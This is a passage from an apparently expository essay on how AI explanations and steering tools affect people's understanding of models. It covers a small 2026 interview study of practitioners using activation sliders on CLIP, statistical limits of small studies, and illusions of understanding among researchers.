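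If a study measures an effect of zero, the number of participants limits which effect sizes it can rule out. With 50 people in each group and a standard deviation of 12 points in individual accuracy changes, the 95% interval for the effect would run from about −5 to +5 points. The calculation has to use one score per person, because 20 predictions by the same person are not independent.

People in this example would tend to expect correct grammar even without the explanation. In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2023) argue that readers fill the gaps in an explanation with their own assumptions, often by imagining how a person would behave. They count an explanation as successful if further cases don't contradict the reader's resulting picture of the model. A contradiction isn't a failure, because the reader can revise the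 picture and try again. This standard is only as demanding as the search for contradictions, so the sentences on which the rules differ are especially important.

Confidence can indicate which people in a group are better informed, even if everyone in it is too confident. In *How causal information affects decisions*, people answered health questions with or without a causal diagram. On the question about diabetes, the odds of a correct answer were nearly six times as high for people who were very confident as for those who were somewhat confident, whether or not they had seen the diagram.

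### A steering study from 2026

Tools that let people alter a model, instead of only reading about it, might reduce the illusion. In the April 2026 preprint *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues interviewed eight machine-learning researchers and engineers while they used such a tool on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Seven had never used steering before. In one task, words written on an image led the model to misclassify it. In the other, the model assigned women lower-status jobs than men.

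Participants first saw only which features had contributed most to the prediction. They then got a slider for each feature, with

new activation = old activation × (1 + slider setting)

so that −1 removes the feature and +1 doubles it. All eight corrected the model's answers in both tasks, and all eight carried out at least one causal test, changing a feature and judging the result. Six stated a hypothesis before they intervened. Five volunteered limits to their conclusions, for example that the features might not be independent of one another. Before steering, two people expressed strong trust in the explanations, because they seemed plausible and coherent. Afterwards, six based their trust on how the model had responded.

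Labarta and colleagues take the limits that participants volunteered as a sign of well-calibrated reasoning. But calibration is how well confidence matches accuracy, and they did not ask participants for predictions on unseen cases. Other results suggest that fixing an answer requires little understanding. One participant corrected the answer for the image with the misleading text on the fourth attempt, without recognising the problem or finding the feature responsible. Only one of the eight participants understood what the slider did. Several thought it adjusted the model's weights, and one thought it fine-tuned the model.

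A study of eight people can show that a pattern of reasoning occurs, and it can reveal confusions, like the one about the slider, that a larger study should test for. It provides little evidence of how common they are. Even if the eight were a random sample of practitioners, the 95% Wilson interval would run from 31% to 86% for five out of eight, and from 68% to 100% for eight out of eight. The study also can't show that steering changed anyone's reasoning, because everyone used the sliders second, after practice with the tool, and there was no comparison group. Both faults were also easy to spot in the images. Labarta and colleagues acknowledge these limits.

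They found only two earlier studies that measured how steering affects its users. One, with 12 people, mainly assessed how usable a tool was. The other, with 190, tested whether readers noticed the emotion steering had added to a text. Neither measured whether people could predict the model's behavior better.

### Illusions among researchers

Researchers who build and use these tools can have the same illusions as their participants. Messeri and Crockett (2024) describe three that AI tools may encourage in scientists. The first is the illusion of explanatory depth. The second is the illusion of exploratory breadth, in which scientists think they are considering every testable hypothesis but consider only those their tools can test. The third is the illusion of objectivity, the mistaken belief that a tool has no standpoint. Messeri and Crockett fear that a few methods and viewpoints will dominate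 as a result, and that scientists will produce more while understanding less. They base this argument on earlier research and don't measure how often it happens.

Shiffrin and colleagues add that people may feel they know things they could easily look up with a search engine or an AI, and may mistake a shallow answer for a deep one because they trust its source. Heck is less worried about incomplete explanations as such, since every causal explanation leaves something out. Scientists who treat their explanations as provisional and try to falsify them will be more aware of what they don't know.

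In the steering study, seven of the eight participants tested their ideas by suppressing a feature, and only two tried amplifying one. Labarta and colleagues suggest that the tool may have encouraged this because it ranked features by how much they contributed to the wrong answer. A participant who suppressed the top few features and saw the answer change might feel they had investigated thoroughly without having considered causes missing from the list. Researchers could test for this by including some faults that no feature on the list can explain and recording how confident people are in their explanations of these faults.
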